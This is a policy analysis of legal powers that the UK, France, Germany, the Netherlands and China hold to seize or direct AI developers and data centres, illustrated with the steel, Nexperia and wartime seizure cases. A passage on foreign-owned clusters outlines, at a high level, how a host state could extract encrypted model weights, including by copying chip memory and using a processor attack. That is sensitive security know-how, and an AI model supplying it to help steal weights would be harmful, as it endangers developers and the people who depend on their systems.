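It did the same for steel in April 2025. British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, had moved to shut the company's blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, as Fortune (2026) reports. On Friday 11 April the government announced that it would recall Parliament. The Commons met at eleven the next morning, according to Hansard's *House of Commons* (2025), and the bill became law that day. The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* notes that the five-page text did not change between introduction and enactment.

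The UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* applies when a minister thinks a steel company has stopped using certain assets in England, or may stop, and that keeping them in use is in the public interest. The minister can then direct the company to sign contracts, appoint officers, make payments or stay out of insolvency proceedings. If the company disobeys, or the minister thinks there is a risk that it will, the minister can do anything with the assets that the company itself could do. Officials may enter the site by force.

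The minister may also require anyone on the premises, and anyone else who deals with the company or the assets, to give whatever assistance he reasonably needs. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. In a law written for AI, the same wording would cover the engineers in the building and the cloud provider that owned the chips. But researchers working under threat of prison might not produce a good model.

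The minister may, however, give directions under the Act only to secure the "continued and safe use" of the assets he has named. An AI law closely modelled on the Act would let him keep a data centre running or an existing model available, but would probably not let him order the training of a forbidden model. Parliament would have to write a broader purpose clause to allow that, and could easily do so if a majority wanted it.

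The government controlled British Steel for 15 months without owning it. By July 2026 the intervention had cost the public £555 million, according to figures reported by Manx Radio. Taking ownership required a second law, which went through the normal stages. The UK Parliament's papers on the *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* show that it was introduced on 14 May and enacted on 15 July. The government nationalized the company the next day. The bill covered any business that makes or processes iron or steel as part of its operations. In a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*, one member asked whether a company with 1% of its operations in steel could be nationalized.

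Compensation for British Steel's former owner, Jingye, is still in dispute. Under the 2025 Act, the minister "may" compensate people for their losses and can recover his expenses from the company as a debt. After the nationalization, ministers left an independent valuation to determine whether Jingye should get anything. Jingye called the offer "virtually zero" and opened consultations under an investment treaty (Global Times, *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization*, 2026). It was still demanding payment in late August (Arnoldi, *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment*, 2026).

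An earlier case favours the government. When Britain nationalized the failing bank Northern Rock in 2008, Parliament told the valuer to assume that the bank had no state support. The valuer found the shares worthless, and the shareholders lost their challenges in the British courts and at the European Court of Human Rights. An AI developer that was profitable without state support would be in a stronger position than either company.

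### France

France has the most direct legal power over a company like Mistral. In August 2023, a military planning law rewrote the requisition chapter of the country's defence code (*Code de la défense*). The government may now requisition any person, company, goods or services to meet a "present or foreseeable" threat to activities essential to the life of the nation, the protection of the population, the country's territory or its institutions. A threat that would call on France's international defence commitments also qualifies.

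The cabinet decides by decree, and in urgent defence cases an ordinary decree is enough. Neither kind of decree needs a vote in parliament. A foreseeable threat is sufficient grounds, so the government could act before a crisis began. It must keep the measure proportionate, and it may requisition only if it has no other adequate means available in time. Compensation covers direct material loss but not lost profit. The difference could be very large for an AI developer, because most of its value lies in expected profit.

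The French power also covers labour, unlike the American seizure statutes. The government used a similar power under a separate law during a refinery strike in October 2022, when prefects, the state's local representatives, ordered some strikers back to fuel depots. Administrative courts in Rouen and Lille refused to suspend those orders. But the strikers' work was routine and anyone could check it, whereas a researcher ordered to invent a better training method can comply and still achieve nothing.

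The planning law also lets the state require companies to keep strategic stocks and to fill defence orders before others. In March 2024 the armed forces minister, Sébastien Lecornu, publicly raised the possibility of requisition to speed up production of Aster air-defence missiles. An order to Mistral for more computing time would resemble these measures, but an order for a frontier model would go well beyond them.

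The code does not mention software or AI models. French law generally treats intangibles as property, so model weights probably count as "goods", and training a model seems to be a service. French patent law also lets the state take a licence for defence needs without the inventor's consent. That would help little with a model, because trade secrecy and copyright, rather than patents, protect most of what a developer has.

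### Germany

The strongest powers Germany has recently used over companies apply only to energy. In early April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Russian gas company Gazprom tried to give up its German subsidiary, Gazprom Germania, through an unapproved sale, and the new owner ordered its liquidation. On 4 April, the economics ministry responded by using foreign trade law to place the company under the trusteeship of the federal network regulator. The regulator took over the shareholders' voting rights and could dismiss and appoint managers, but the owner kept the shares.

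Parliament then amended the Energy Security Act to give trusteeships a firmer legal basis. The ministry may now impose one when a company that runs critical energy infrastructure is in danger of failing to do its job, threatening the security of supply. Each trusteeship lasts up to six months and can be renewed. The Act also allows expropriation, with compensation.

In September 2022 the ministry used the amended Act to put two German subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft under trusteeship. The subsidiaries held stakes in three refineries. Rosneft sued, but the Federal Administrative Court rejected its challenge in March 2023, and by September 2025 the ministry had renewed the trusteeship six times. A legally temporary measure can therefore last for years, so a treaty partner should not assume that a government's control of an AI company will be brief because the government calls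 it provisional.

Germany's trusteeship over Gazprom Germania ended in nationalization. In May 2022, Russia retaliated against the trusteeship by imposing sanctions on the company and its subsidiaries, which cut off their Russian gas and forced them to buy replacements at very high prices. Although Germany controlled the company, it had to spend heavily to keep it running. In November, the government reduced the company's share capital to zero and issued new shares to a federal holding company.

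The largest transaction, the purchase of the gas importer Uniper, required no coercion. Uniper was close to collapse because Russia had stopped delivering gas that Uniper had promised to its customers. In September 2022 the government agreed to put in €8 billion of new capital and to pay the Finnish majority owner, Fortum, about €480 million for its shares. This gave it about 99% of the company. A state could acquire a failing AI developer in the same way.

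For other industries, Germany has older laws that let the government direct the supply of goods and services, requisition property and keep workers in essential jobs. Most of the wartime provisions apply only after the Bundestag, the lower house, activates them, which it can do by declaring a "state of tension" with a two-thirds majority. These laws are likely to cover a data centre and its services, but legislators wrote them with fuel, food and factory goods in mind, and it is uncertain how they would apply to a file of model weights. The government would probably need a new law to obtain a developer's model in peacetime.

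### The Netherlands and Nexperia

The Nexperia case is the closest recent parallel to a dispute over an AI company, because the Dutch government was trying to keep knowledge as well as factories in the country. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips in bulk for cars and electronics. The Chinese technology group Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020.

In 2025 the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs received indications that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving machinery, money and intellectual property out of the group to a foreign company he controlled. The minister, Vincent Karremans, later wrote in the ministry's *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) that there were also plans to close or greatly shrink the European sites. Zhang has denied the allegations.

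On 30 September Karremans issued an order under the Goods Availability Act of 1952. No government had used the Act before, according to DutchNews.nl's *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025). The Act lets any minister give orders to the holder of goods if the minister thinks this necessary to keep the goods available in preparation for emergencies. A written question in the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house, quoted this wording and asked which emergency Karremans had in mind. On its face, the Act can be used to prepare for an emergency that has not yet happened. The ministry told parliament that the order was the only suitable and proportionate measure of those it had examined.

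The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia's production, its knowledge or its survival. It was to last at most a year, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The order allowed ordinary production to continue, and Karremans wrote that production had to continue. He insisted that the order was not a takeover and described the state's role as supervisory.

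He also kept the government's veto over the major chipmaker secret for 12 days, citing the company's commercial interests. The public learned of the order on 12 October because third parties had disclosed it, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs told parliament two days later.

A court exercised most of the control over the company's management. On 1 October several Nexperia directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes about how companies are run. The state joined the case to explain its order, and on 6 October the ministry urged "rapid intervention", according to a Caixin Global timeline (2025). The court suspended Zhang, appointed a director with a casting vote and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator.

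China responded on 4 October by requiring export licences for chips from Nexperia's Chinese sites. This was effective because Nexperia's factories in Germany and Britain produce silicon wafers, which plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut into chips, package and test. Customers soon ran short of chips, and some had to stop production. The plants in Malaysia and the Philippines kept working but could not replace the lost supply.

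The United States and China announced on 1 November that they had agreed on a way to resume exports, and deliveries partly recovered. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presented the suspension as a constructive step towards China. Nexperia still had to inform him if it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites. In parliament, a member of the small party Volt asked whether the Act would have been enough without the court's measures.

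Suspending the order did not restore Wingtech's control, because the court's measures stayed in place. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber upheld those measures and ordered an investigation. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* describes how a rift between the Chinese divisions and the rest of the group had severely disrupted production. It also states that Wingtech's holding company still owned the shares and that the minister's order played no role in the ruling.

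In May Wingtech took the dispute to China, suing Nexperia and its managers in a Dongguan court for 8 billion yuan and the return of its control of the company. The court froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets, along with Nexperia's stakes in several Chinese subsidiaries. In November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims it had filed in China and not to enforce a Chinese court order, with penalties of up to €300 million if it did not comply, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

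Wingtech said it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The court-appointed officials have begun looking for investors who might buy a majority or minority stake. They deny planning to split up the company, but Wingtech says they have proposed separating Nexperia's Chinese operations, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

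The ministry gained the power to block the movement of machines, money and know-how, and a right to information about it. These powers may well have achieved their immediate aim. When Karremans suspended the order, he reported no sign that the group was continuing the behaviour that had worried him.

The Dutch economy minister's order did not give him the power to choose Nexperia's managers, vote its shares or tell it what to make. He also could not get finished chips out of China. A similar order could stop an AI developer from sending its weights and best engineers abroad. That would keep the capability in reserve, but the government would need other powers to use it.

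### China

Under China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can order mobilization when the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is threatened. A 2020 revision of the broader National Defense Law added threats to "development interests", which could include losing a technological race. Once mobilization begins, the authorities may requisition civilian facilities, equipment, premises and other materials, and no organisation or individual may refuse. They can also call up most adults of working age for defence service and place industries, including information networks, under special control.

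China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 applies even when no mobilization has been declared. Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep what they learn of it secret. Intelligence officers can also requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings. The law does not mention AI models, but the duty to assist has no obvious limit, and a company would find it hard to argue that it excludes handing over a copy of its model weights.

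A company would also have few places to make that argument. China's Administrative Litigation Law bars courts from hearing suits over acts of state in fields such as national defence. Companies do sometimes delay or bargain. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give their customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. In November 2020 regulators halted the share offering of Alibaba's affiliate Ant. By September 2021, about two years after the reported refusal, Ant's main consumer-credit service was sending its data to the central bank's own system, and the state had not nationalized any of these companies.

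The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that Beijing has less reason to seize an AI laboratory because it can steer one through licensing, security reviews, state purchasing and the allocation of compute. Even in a crisis over Taiwan, according to the article, the first steps would be tighter licences, mandatory government access and direct instructions, with formal nationalization as a last resort. It also finds no evidence that China's AI laboratories are deeply involved in its military industry, whereas American laboratories already supply the Pentagon. This is one analyst's commentary, but it fits what happened to Ant.

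The article also warns that forced cooperation may not produce frontier work, because a laboratory could lose its best researchers and be slowed down by official reporting. The experience of the developer DeepSeek offers some support for this. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but that it could not complete a training run on them and went back to Nvidia chips for training.

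### The powers compared

| State and law | Trigger | Who decides | What the state may take or order | Compensation | Court review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK: Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Threat of serious damage to welfare, environment or security | Ministers; Parliament must approve within days | Goods, premises and services; no military conscription or strike ban; regulations could name software | At the government's choice, subject to human rights law | Ordinary courts |
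| UK: steel Act of 2025 | Risk that a steel company stops using assets | One minister | Control of assets and management; help from staff and suppliers; steel only | Discretionary | Ordinary courts |
| France: *Code de la défense* | Present or foreseeable threat to the nation | Cabinet, by decree | Goods, premises, services and labour; software probably covered but not named | Direct material loss, not lost profit | Administrative courts |
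| Germany: Energy Security Act | Danger to energy supply | Economics ministry | Voting rights and management of energy companies; ownership as a further step | For expropriation | Federal Administrative Court |
| Germany: wartime supply laws | Mostly a state of tension or defence | Bundestag activates them; government applies them | Goods, premises, services and some labour; software unclear | Yes, for requisitioned property | Administrative and civil courts |
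| Netherlands: Goods Availability Act 1952 | Need to keep goods available in preparation for emergencies | Any minister | Orders about goods; used to protect know-how; no labour; software untested | In dispute at Nexperia | Administrative courts |
| China: mobilization law | Mobilization after a threat to the state | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Equipment, premises, materials and labour; software not named | For damage or property not returned | Very little |
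| China: intelligence law | Needs of intelligence work | Intelligence agencies | Assistance of any kind; vehicles, communications equipment and buildings; software not named | Costs and damage | Very little |

Every state on the list has some law that could plausibly apply to a data centre, although the German and British powers might require a grave emergency. It is less certain that these laws cover model weights and code. Laws about "goods" or "materials" are written for cases where the owner loses what the state takes, but a company whose model is copied still has the model. A court might therefore treat the copying as a requisition, a compulsory licence or no taking at all.

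A government can often order a developer to run or adapt its model on the state's behalf instead of demanding the model file. France and China have the clearest powers to do this. The Dutch order could not have compelled such a service, and Germany's energy trusteeships do not extend to AI companies.

### Laws that do not exist yet

For a treaty partner, a list of current statutes is a poor guide to what a government could do in a crisis, because legislatures can grant new powers within days. British ministers had no special power over steelworks on 10 April 2025, but by 12 April a new law let them enter one by force. In 2008, Parliament took three days to pass the law that allowed the nationalization of Northern Rock. Germany's bank rescue law of October 2008 and France's coronavirus emergency law of March 2020 each went from the cabinet to the statute book within a week. All four laws passed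 in far less time than the four months' notice that Finke proposes for leaving an AI agreement.

These laws passed quickly partly because few legislators wanted to be blamed for delay. A law to seize an AI company and break an international agreement would be more divisive, and a government without a secure majority might lose the vote. Germany's constitution also forbids laws that restrict basic rights in a single case only, so the Bundestag would have to write general rules for a class of companies, as it did for energy. In the European Union, a government that puts money into a company may also need the Commission's approval, which Germany obtained for Uniper and the former Gazprom Germania.

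A renouncing state could pass a law forbidding its ministers to commandeer AI companies. This would offer some protection, because the government would have to get the law repealed before acting. But the legislature could repeal it in a day, and in Britain no Parliament can bind the next one.

A government that needs new legislation has to publish a bill and defend it, which warns its treaty partners, but using an old law with a broad trigger may give them no warning. The Dutch cabinet that intervened at Nexperia was a caretaker government a month away from an election, and might have struggled to pass such a contentious law. It only needed one minister to sign an order under a law unused for 73 years, and China's government could have learned of the order from the company before the Dutch parliament did. Partners assessing a renouncing state should therefore first ask which orders a minister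 can give alone and in secret.

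## Can a state draw on data centres that foreign companies own?

A government can enforce its orders most effectively on its own territory, but much of the world's AI hardware is in countries where foreign companies control it. The host state can usually seize the building and the chips, but it has less control over the models that run there and the engineers, often abroad, who manage the machines. The company's home state can give orders to the company but cannot send police to the data centre.

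### One cluster, several countries

A working cluster has three parts that may be in different countries: the building with its chips, the company that owns or rents them, and the models, along with the passwords and encryption keys needed to use the machines.

Stargate UAE, under construction in Abu Dhabi, is a large current example. It will cost $30 billion and provide one gigawatt of capacity, and the first 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus.

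The Emirati company G42 is building the cluster for OpenAI, in partnership with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42. The Emirati state therefore hardly needs to seize the building, but the main user, the models and the chip supplier are American. Amazon's data centres in the UAE are a simpler case, because Amazon runs them itself.

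Gulf officials hoped that American chips would let the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain train their own frontier models, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*.

### What the host can take

A host government can post guards at a data centre within hours and stop anyone from removing the chips. It can also cut the power, which stops the owner from using the site but does not give the government an AI model. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*), so it could not run for long without the state's cooperation.

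To get an AI model from a foreign-owned data centre, the host state would have to erase the servers, install its own software and train the model itself. This is feasible with Nvidia chips, because their software is widely available and many engineers know it. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches. Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves would be harder to use, because they depend more on those companies' own software.

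The host also needs people who can run a large training job, and the UAE has some. In 2023 a government research institute in Abu Dhabi trained a model called Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. Falcon was well short of the best models of the time, but the team learned to train a large model on a foreign company's machines. Stargate UAE would give such a team far more chips. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) gives a figure of roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt, so the first 200 megawatts would hold about 100,000.

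### What the owner can withhold

A company can keep its best model out of a country by never storing the weights there. But to serve customers from a data centre in the country, it must put a copy of the weights on the local machines. It can encrypt that copy and keep the keys on a server in its home country, so each machine must request a key when it starts.

The host's best chance of getting the weights is to cut the network but keep the machines running, and then try to copy the weights out of the chips' memory. Cutting the power would erase the decrypted copy in memory and leave the disks locked, while leaving the network connected would let the owner withdraw the keys and erase the disks remotely.

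Some newer processors also protect data while processing it, but this protection is weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secrets from protected server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Encryption would therefore delay a government with undisturbed possession of the hardware, but might not stop it. Even a delay helps the owner, because models lose value quickly.

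The owner's engineers usually run a cluster remotely, deciding which machines do which job and replacing those that fail. A host state that locked them out would have to rebuild the system they use to manage the cluster. No government is known to have done this with a large AI cluster, so any estimate of how long it would take is a guess.

Losing access to spare parts would hurt more slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost about 6% of its chips in a year at that rate. A host could also strip some of the seized machines for parts to repair the rest. Losing software updates would matter even less in the short run, because the installed versions would keep working. A supply cut-off would do little to stop a training run of a few months, though it would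 make the cluster a poor long-term asset.

### The controls agreed in the Gulf

The United States has been cautious about which companies in the UAE receive its best chips. A 2025 agreement envisaged up to 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to PC Gamer's *The US has approved billions worth of Nvidia GPU exports*. But Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that the first licences covered only data centres operated by American companies. Washington did not approve chips for G42 and Humain until November 2025, when it allowed each the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. These approvals were conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

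In July 2026 the United States relaxed its export controls for the UAE, citing the country's status as a major defence partner, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Advanced chips can now move to or within the UAE without a licence, but only if every final recipient and user there is on an approved list, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The list includes American companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, ThePrint reports. Because the condition covers transfers within the country, seizing Microsoft's chips for an Emirati body that is not on the list would break American law. The UAE could ignore that law at home, but doing so would put its next shipment of chips at risk.

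G42 is also piloting a monitoring system that, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, gives American partners a real-time view of the chips and tracks every workload cryptographically. G42 says it will also verify where the hardware is and who physically controls it. Both descriptions come from the side that wants the chips. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, G42 was relying on its security measures to show that no chips would be diverted to China.

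If the Emirati government itself took over a cluster, the monitoring system would warn Washington, which would either see unfamiliar workloads or lose its view altogether. But the system would not stop the machines from running.

The campus may also become harder to monitor. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times reports that Emirati officials now plan to spread most of the project across the country and are considering putting some of it underground or inside mountains. This would protect the chips from missiles but give a treaty partner more sites to find and inspect.

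### Control from the owner's home country

The owner's home government can cut off a model without touching the data centre. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that a producing state can withdraw a model within days, even from its allies. A host state that relies on a foreign company's model in a crisis could therefore lose access just as quickly.

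Until November 2026, American export controls covered shipping a chip but not renting out its computing power, so a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to an opinion that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014.

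The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of this gap. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know that it will supply significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The agency decides each application case by case, and the requirement does not apply to commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

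The threshold for "significant" is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. About 760 H100s would reach it. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between them.

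The rule still applies after delivery. If a data centre later serves a covered company above the threshold, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if it took no part in the original sale. Operators that already served such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on chips.

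The agency can also restrict maintenance. Guidance from earlier in 2026 let legitimate data centres keep using and servicing their chips, but only "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

The November rule restricts customers from particular countries, so it would not by itself stop the UAE from using a seized cluster. But it shows that a government can limit who uses machines abroad that it does not own. Such limits depend on owners and hosts wanting more American chips. They would work well against a cloud company looking for customers, but less well against a government that had decided to break an AI agreement and already expected to lose its supply of chips.

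### The law on taking foreign property

International law allows a state to expropriate foreign property on its territory. Most investment treaties require the taking to serve a public purpose, be non-discriminatory and follow due process, and require the state to pay compensation. The usual standard is "prompt, adequate and effective" payment of the property's market value just before the taking. Tribunals can also find an expropriation where a government takes over management but leaves the owner with legal title, so a measure that the government calls temporary supervision may still count as expropriation.

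An emergency AI programme would probably count as a public purpose. The government would be more open to a claim of discrimination if it took American clusters and spared those of its own citizens, although it could answer that only the American ones were large enough.

Investment treaties usually let a company bring a claim against the host state without waiting for its own government to act. As of 2025, the United States had no bilateral investment treaty with the UAE or Saudi Arabia. An American company there would instead have to rely on an arbitration clause in its contract, an investment routed through a country that has such a treaty with the host, or diplomatic help from the US government.

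Some treaties also exempt measures that protect essential security. In 2011 India cancelled a contract that let a company called Devas use satellite capacity and radio spectrum, partly because the armed forces needed the spectrum. In 2016 a tribunal found that the security exception covered the 60% of the spectrum meant for military use, and held India liable for the rest. A government that seized a data centre for defence might likewise avoid paying part of the compensation.

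The state would probably not have to pay the remaining compensation until years later. Venezuela took over ConocoPhillips's oil projects in 2007, and a tribunal ordered it to pay about $8.7 billion in 2019. In an emergency, the UAE might be able to afford even a prompt payment of $30 billion for a cluster, since Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds manage well over $1 trillion. The UAE would have more reason to worry about its future chip supply and its defence relationship with the United States, whose troops use an air base near the Stargate site.

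### The ships of 1917 and 1918

Governments faced a similar problem in the First World War, when they badly needed merchant ships and had foreign-owned ones in their ports. Many Dutch ships had been idle in American ports for months because the United States was withholding fuel and export licences, and the Dutch feared German reprisals if their ships sailed for the Allies. On 20 March 1918, after talks on chartering the ships had stalled, President Wilson ordered their seizure. He relied on angary, an old right of countries at war to use neutral property on their territory in return for payment.

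The United States took more than 80 Dutch ships, and Britain seized others in its own ports. The Dutch government protested, but American crews took over the ships. The United States paid for their use and returned the surviving ships after the war. The seized ships were useful quickly because a ship carries most of what it needs and the United States could find sailors to run them. A cluster of Nvidia chips is fairly similar if the country has experienced engineers, but a cluster that only its owner's staff can operate is much less useful to the state that seizes it.

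The dispute in the Norwegian Shipowners' Claims began in August 1917, when an American government corporation requisitioned more than 400 ships under construction in US shipyards. Norwegians held contracts for some of these ships, several of which builders had not yet started. The United States argued that it had taken ships and materials, not the contracts. In October 1922 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague disagreed and awarded the Norwegians about $12 million. The contracts had become very valuable because the war had driven up the price of ships. The United States paid but refused to accept the award as a precedent.

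A government that seized a rented cluster could therefore owe money to its tenants as well as its owner. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI might have the larger claim, for losing computing power it had contracted to use. But the prospect of paying compensation did not stop the United States from requisitioning the Norwegians' ships, and the tribunal did not rule until five years after the requisition and four years after the war.

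A factory at Chorzów, in Upper Silesia, is an even closer legal parallel. One German company owned the plant, which made nitrogen compounds, and another managed it and supplied patents and expertise. Poland took the factory in 1922, and in 1926 the Permanent Court of International Justice found that Poland had expropriated the managing company's rights too. According to Polish accounts, the German staff left with the technical documents, but Ignacy Mościcki, already an expert in nitrogen chemistry, had the plant running again within weeks. A host state with its own AI experts might also recover faster than the departing owner expected.

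### Which state should a foreign-owned cluster count against?

A foreign-owned data centre should usually count against both the host state and the owner's home state, for different reasons. An estimate of the host's breakout time should include the chips and power supply, because the host can seize them in a day. They should weigh more if the chips are of a common type and the host has people who have trained large models. The estimate should leave out any model whose weights or keys are abroad, unless the host is likely to have time to break the encryption.

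The same cluster adds to the home state's capability as long as that state's companies can run it remotely. If the United States had renounced frontier AI and then changed its mind, it could ask OpenAI to start a forbidden training run in Abu Dhabi from an office in San Francisco. Someone watching the building would see only a busy data centre. The UAE could cut the power, but it would first have to find out about the training run.

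Counting data centres only by location would let a state move its frontier programme abroad and claim to have none. If ownership were the only test, whatever G42 owns at Stargate UAE would count as purely Emirati, although G42 is building the cluster for OpenAI. Both methods would miss companies from a third country that rent the chips. The November rule is a useful model because it requires operators to find out where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

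Two states cannot use the same chips at full capacity at once, so negotiators should list a shared cluster under both but count it only once in the world total.

Legal agreements could give foreign owners slightly more protection against seizure by the host state. In 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg agreed that an Estonian government data centre in Luxembourg would have protections like an embassy's, including immunity from search and requisition. G42 (2026) now offers "Digital Embassies", in which a client government keeps legal authority over its systems wherever they run. Such promises mean that a seizure would do more damage to the host's reputation, but the host still controls the police and the power supply. Its treaty partners should therefore keep the chips in its breakout estimate unless the owner can also disable them from abroad.

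## What happened when governments took over industries in wartime?

A government that seizes a company may still not get what it wants from it. Most of the evidence comes from the two world wars, when governments took over railways, mines, gun works and aircraft factories. One reading is that seizures mostly kept existing production going, often during labour disputes and under the same managers, while new capabilities came from willing contractors. American and British records largely support this, with some important exceptions.

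| Case | Trigger | Legal basis | What the government took | Who ran it | How long | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US railways | Congestion and labour trouble | Army Appropriations Act of 1916 | Use of the lines, not title | Railroad Administration, through existing staff | Dec 1917–Mar 1920 | Traffic improved, at a large public loss |
| Smith & Wesson, revolver maker | Company defied a labour ruling | Wartime statutes, later disputed | The works | A government corporation | Sept 1918–Jan 1919 | Continued |
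| US coal mines | Strikes | No specific statute at first, then the War Labor Disputes Act | Possession of the mines | Interior Department, through mine managers | May–Oct 1943; Nov 1943–June 1944 | Held up, despite more strikes |
| Montgomery Ward, mail-order retailer | Company defied labour rulings | As for coal | Offices, shops and warehouses | Commerce Department, then the Army | Apr–May 1944; Dec 1944–Oct 1945 | Little war production at stake |
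| Short Brothers, British aircraft maker | Slow production | Defence Regulation 78 | All the shares | New board, same chairman | From Mar 1943; shares not returned | Up 69% in a year |
| Eldorado, Canadian uranium company | Control of uranium, and secrecy | Wartime emergency order | All the shares | State company, same president | From Jan 1944; shares not returned | Continued |

### American seizures

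In the winter of 1917 the American railways were so congested that war supplies waited for trains. President Wilson took possession of the railways on 28 December and put his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge of 360,000 miles of track and more than two million workers, according to *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*. McAdoo understood that officials could not direct so many people themselves and relied on the railways' existing organisation (Financial History, 2024).

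The government rented the railways without taking title to them, paid the owners a standard return and suspended the laws against pooling traffic, according to Burns's *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)*. In the terms used earlier, it requisitioned a whole industry. The owners received their average net operating income for the three years to June 1917, plus maintenance costs. The total came to just over $1 billion.

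Much of the benefit came from running rival companies as one system. The Railroad Administration could send freight by the best route, regardless of which company lost business. Manufacturers also built more than 100,000 railway cars to standard designs, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*.

It is less clear that the government needed to take over the railroads. *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads* judges that the lines ran efficiently and prospered. But wages and other costs rose faster than charges, and the government lost more than $1 billion in 26 months. Critics argue that regulators had left the railroads short of money before the war by refusing higher freight rates. If so, higher rates and permission to cooperate might have been enough. The government returned the lines in March 1920, 16 months after the armistice,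 going by the dates in Claussen's *Railroad Administration, U.S.*

The Army also seized several factories during the First World War, and usually gave them to a company that wanted to use them. Justice Felix Frankfurter listed these cases in an appendix to his opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's 1952 steel decision. In Lowell, Massachusetts, the Army took a carpet company's premises for the United States Cartridge Company to make cartridges in. In Hoboken, New Jersey, it took premises from three companies, including a tea company, for the arms maker Remington. When the Liberty Ordnance Company ran short of money and failed to deliver 75-millimetre guns, the Army turned its plant over to the American Can Company.

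Smith & Wesson refused to accept a ruling by the war labour board, so in September 1918 the government took over its works and ended its discrimination against union members. This settled the labour question, but the war ended two months later, too soon for the seizure to show much about production under government control.

American seizures became much more common in the Second World War. Frankfurter lists about 50 in labour disputes between June 1941 and Japan's surrender in August 1945, and eight for other reasons. WestExec similarly puts the labour seizures at "more than four dozen". The exact number depends on whether a later order covering more mines counts as a new seizure. Presidents made 71 seizures in labour disputes in total, including other periods.

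Workers who would not return for their employer often returned for the government, which held the plant until the two sides settled. Most of the labour seizures followed this pattern. A strike at the General Cable plant in Bayonne, New Jersey, began on 10 August 1942 and ended on the 13th, when the government took over. The government returned the plant a week later. Frankfurter's list shows no stoppage in about ten cases. In most of these, the owner had defied the labour board, and the government seized the plant to enforce the board's ruling. S. A. Woods, a machinery company in Boston, lost control of its plant for three years this way.

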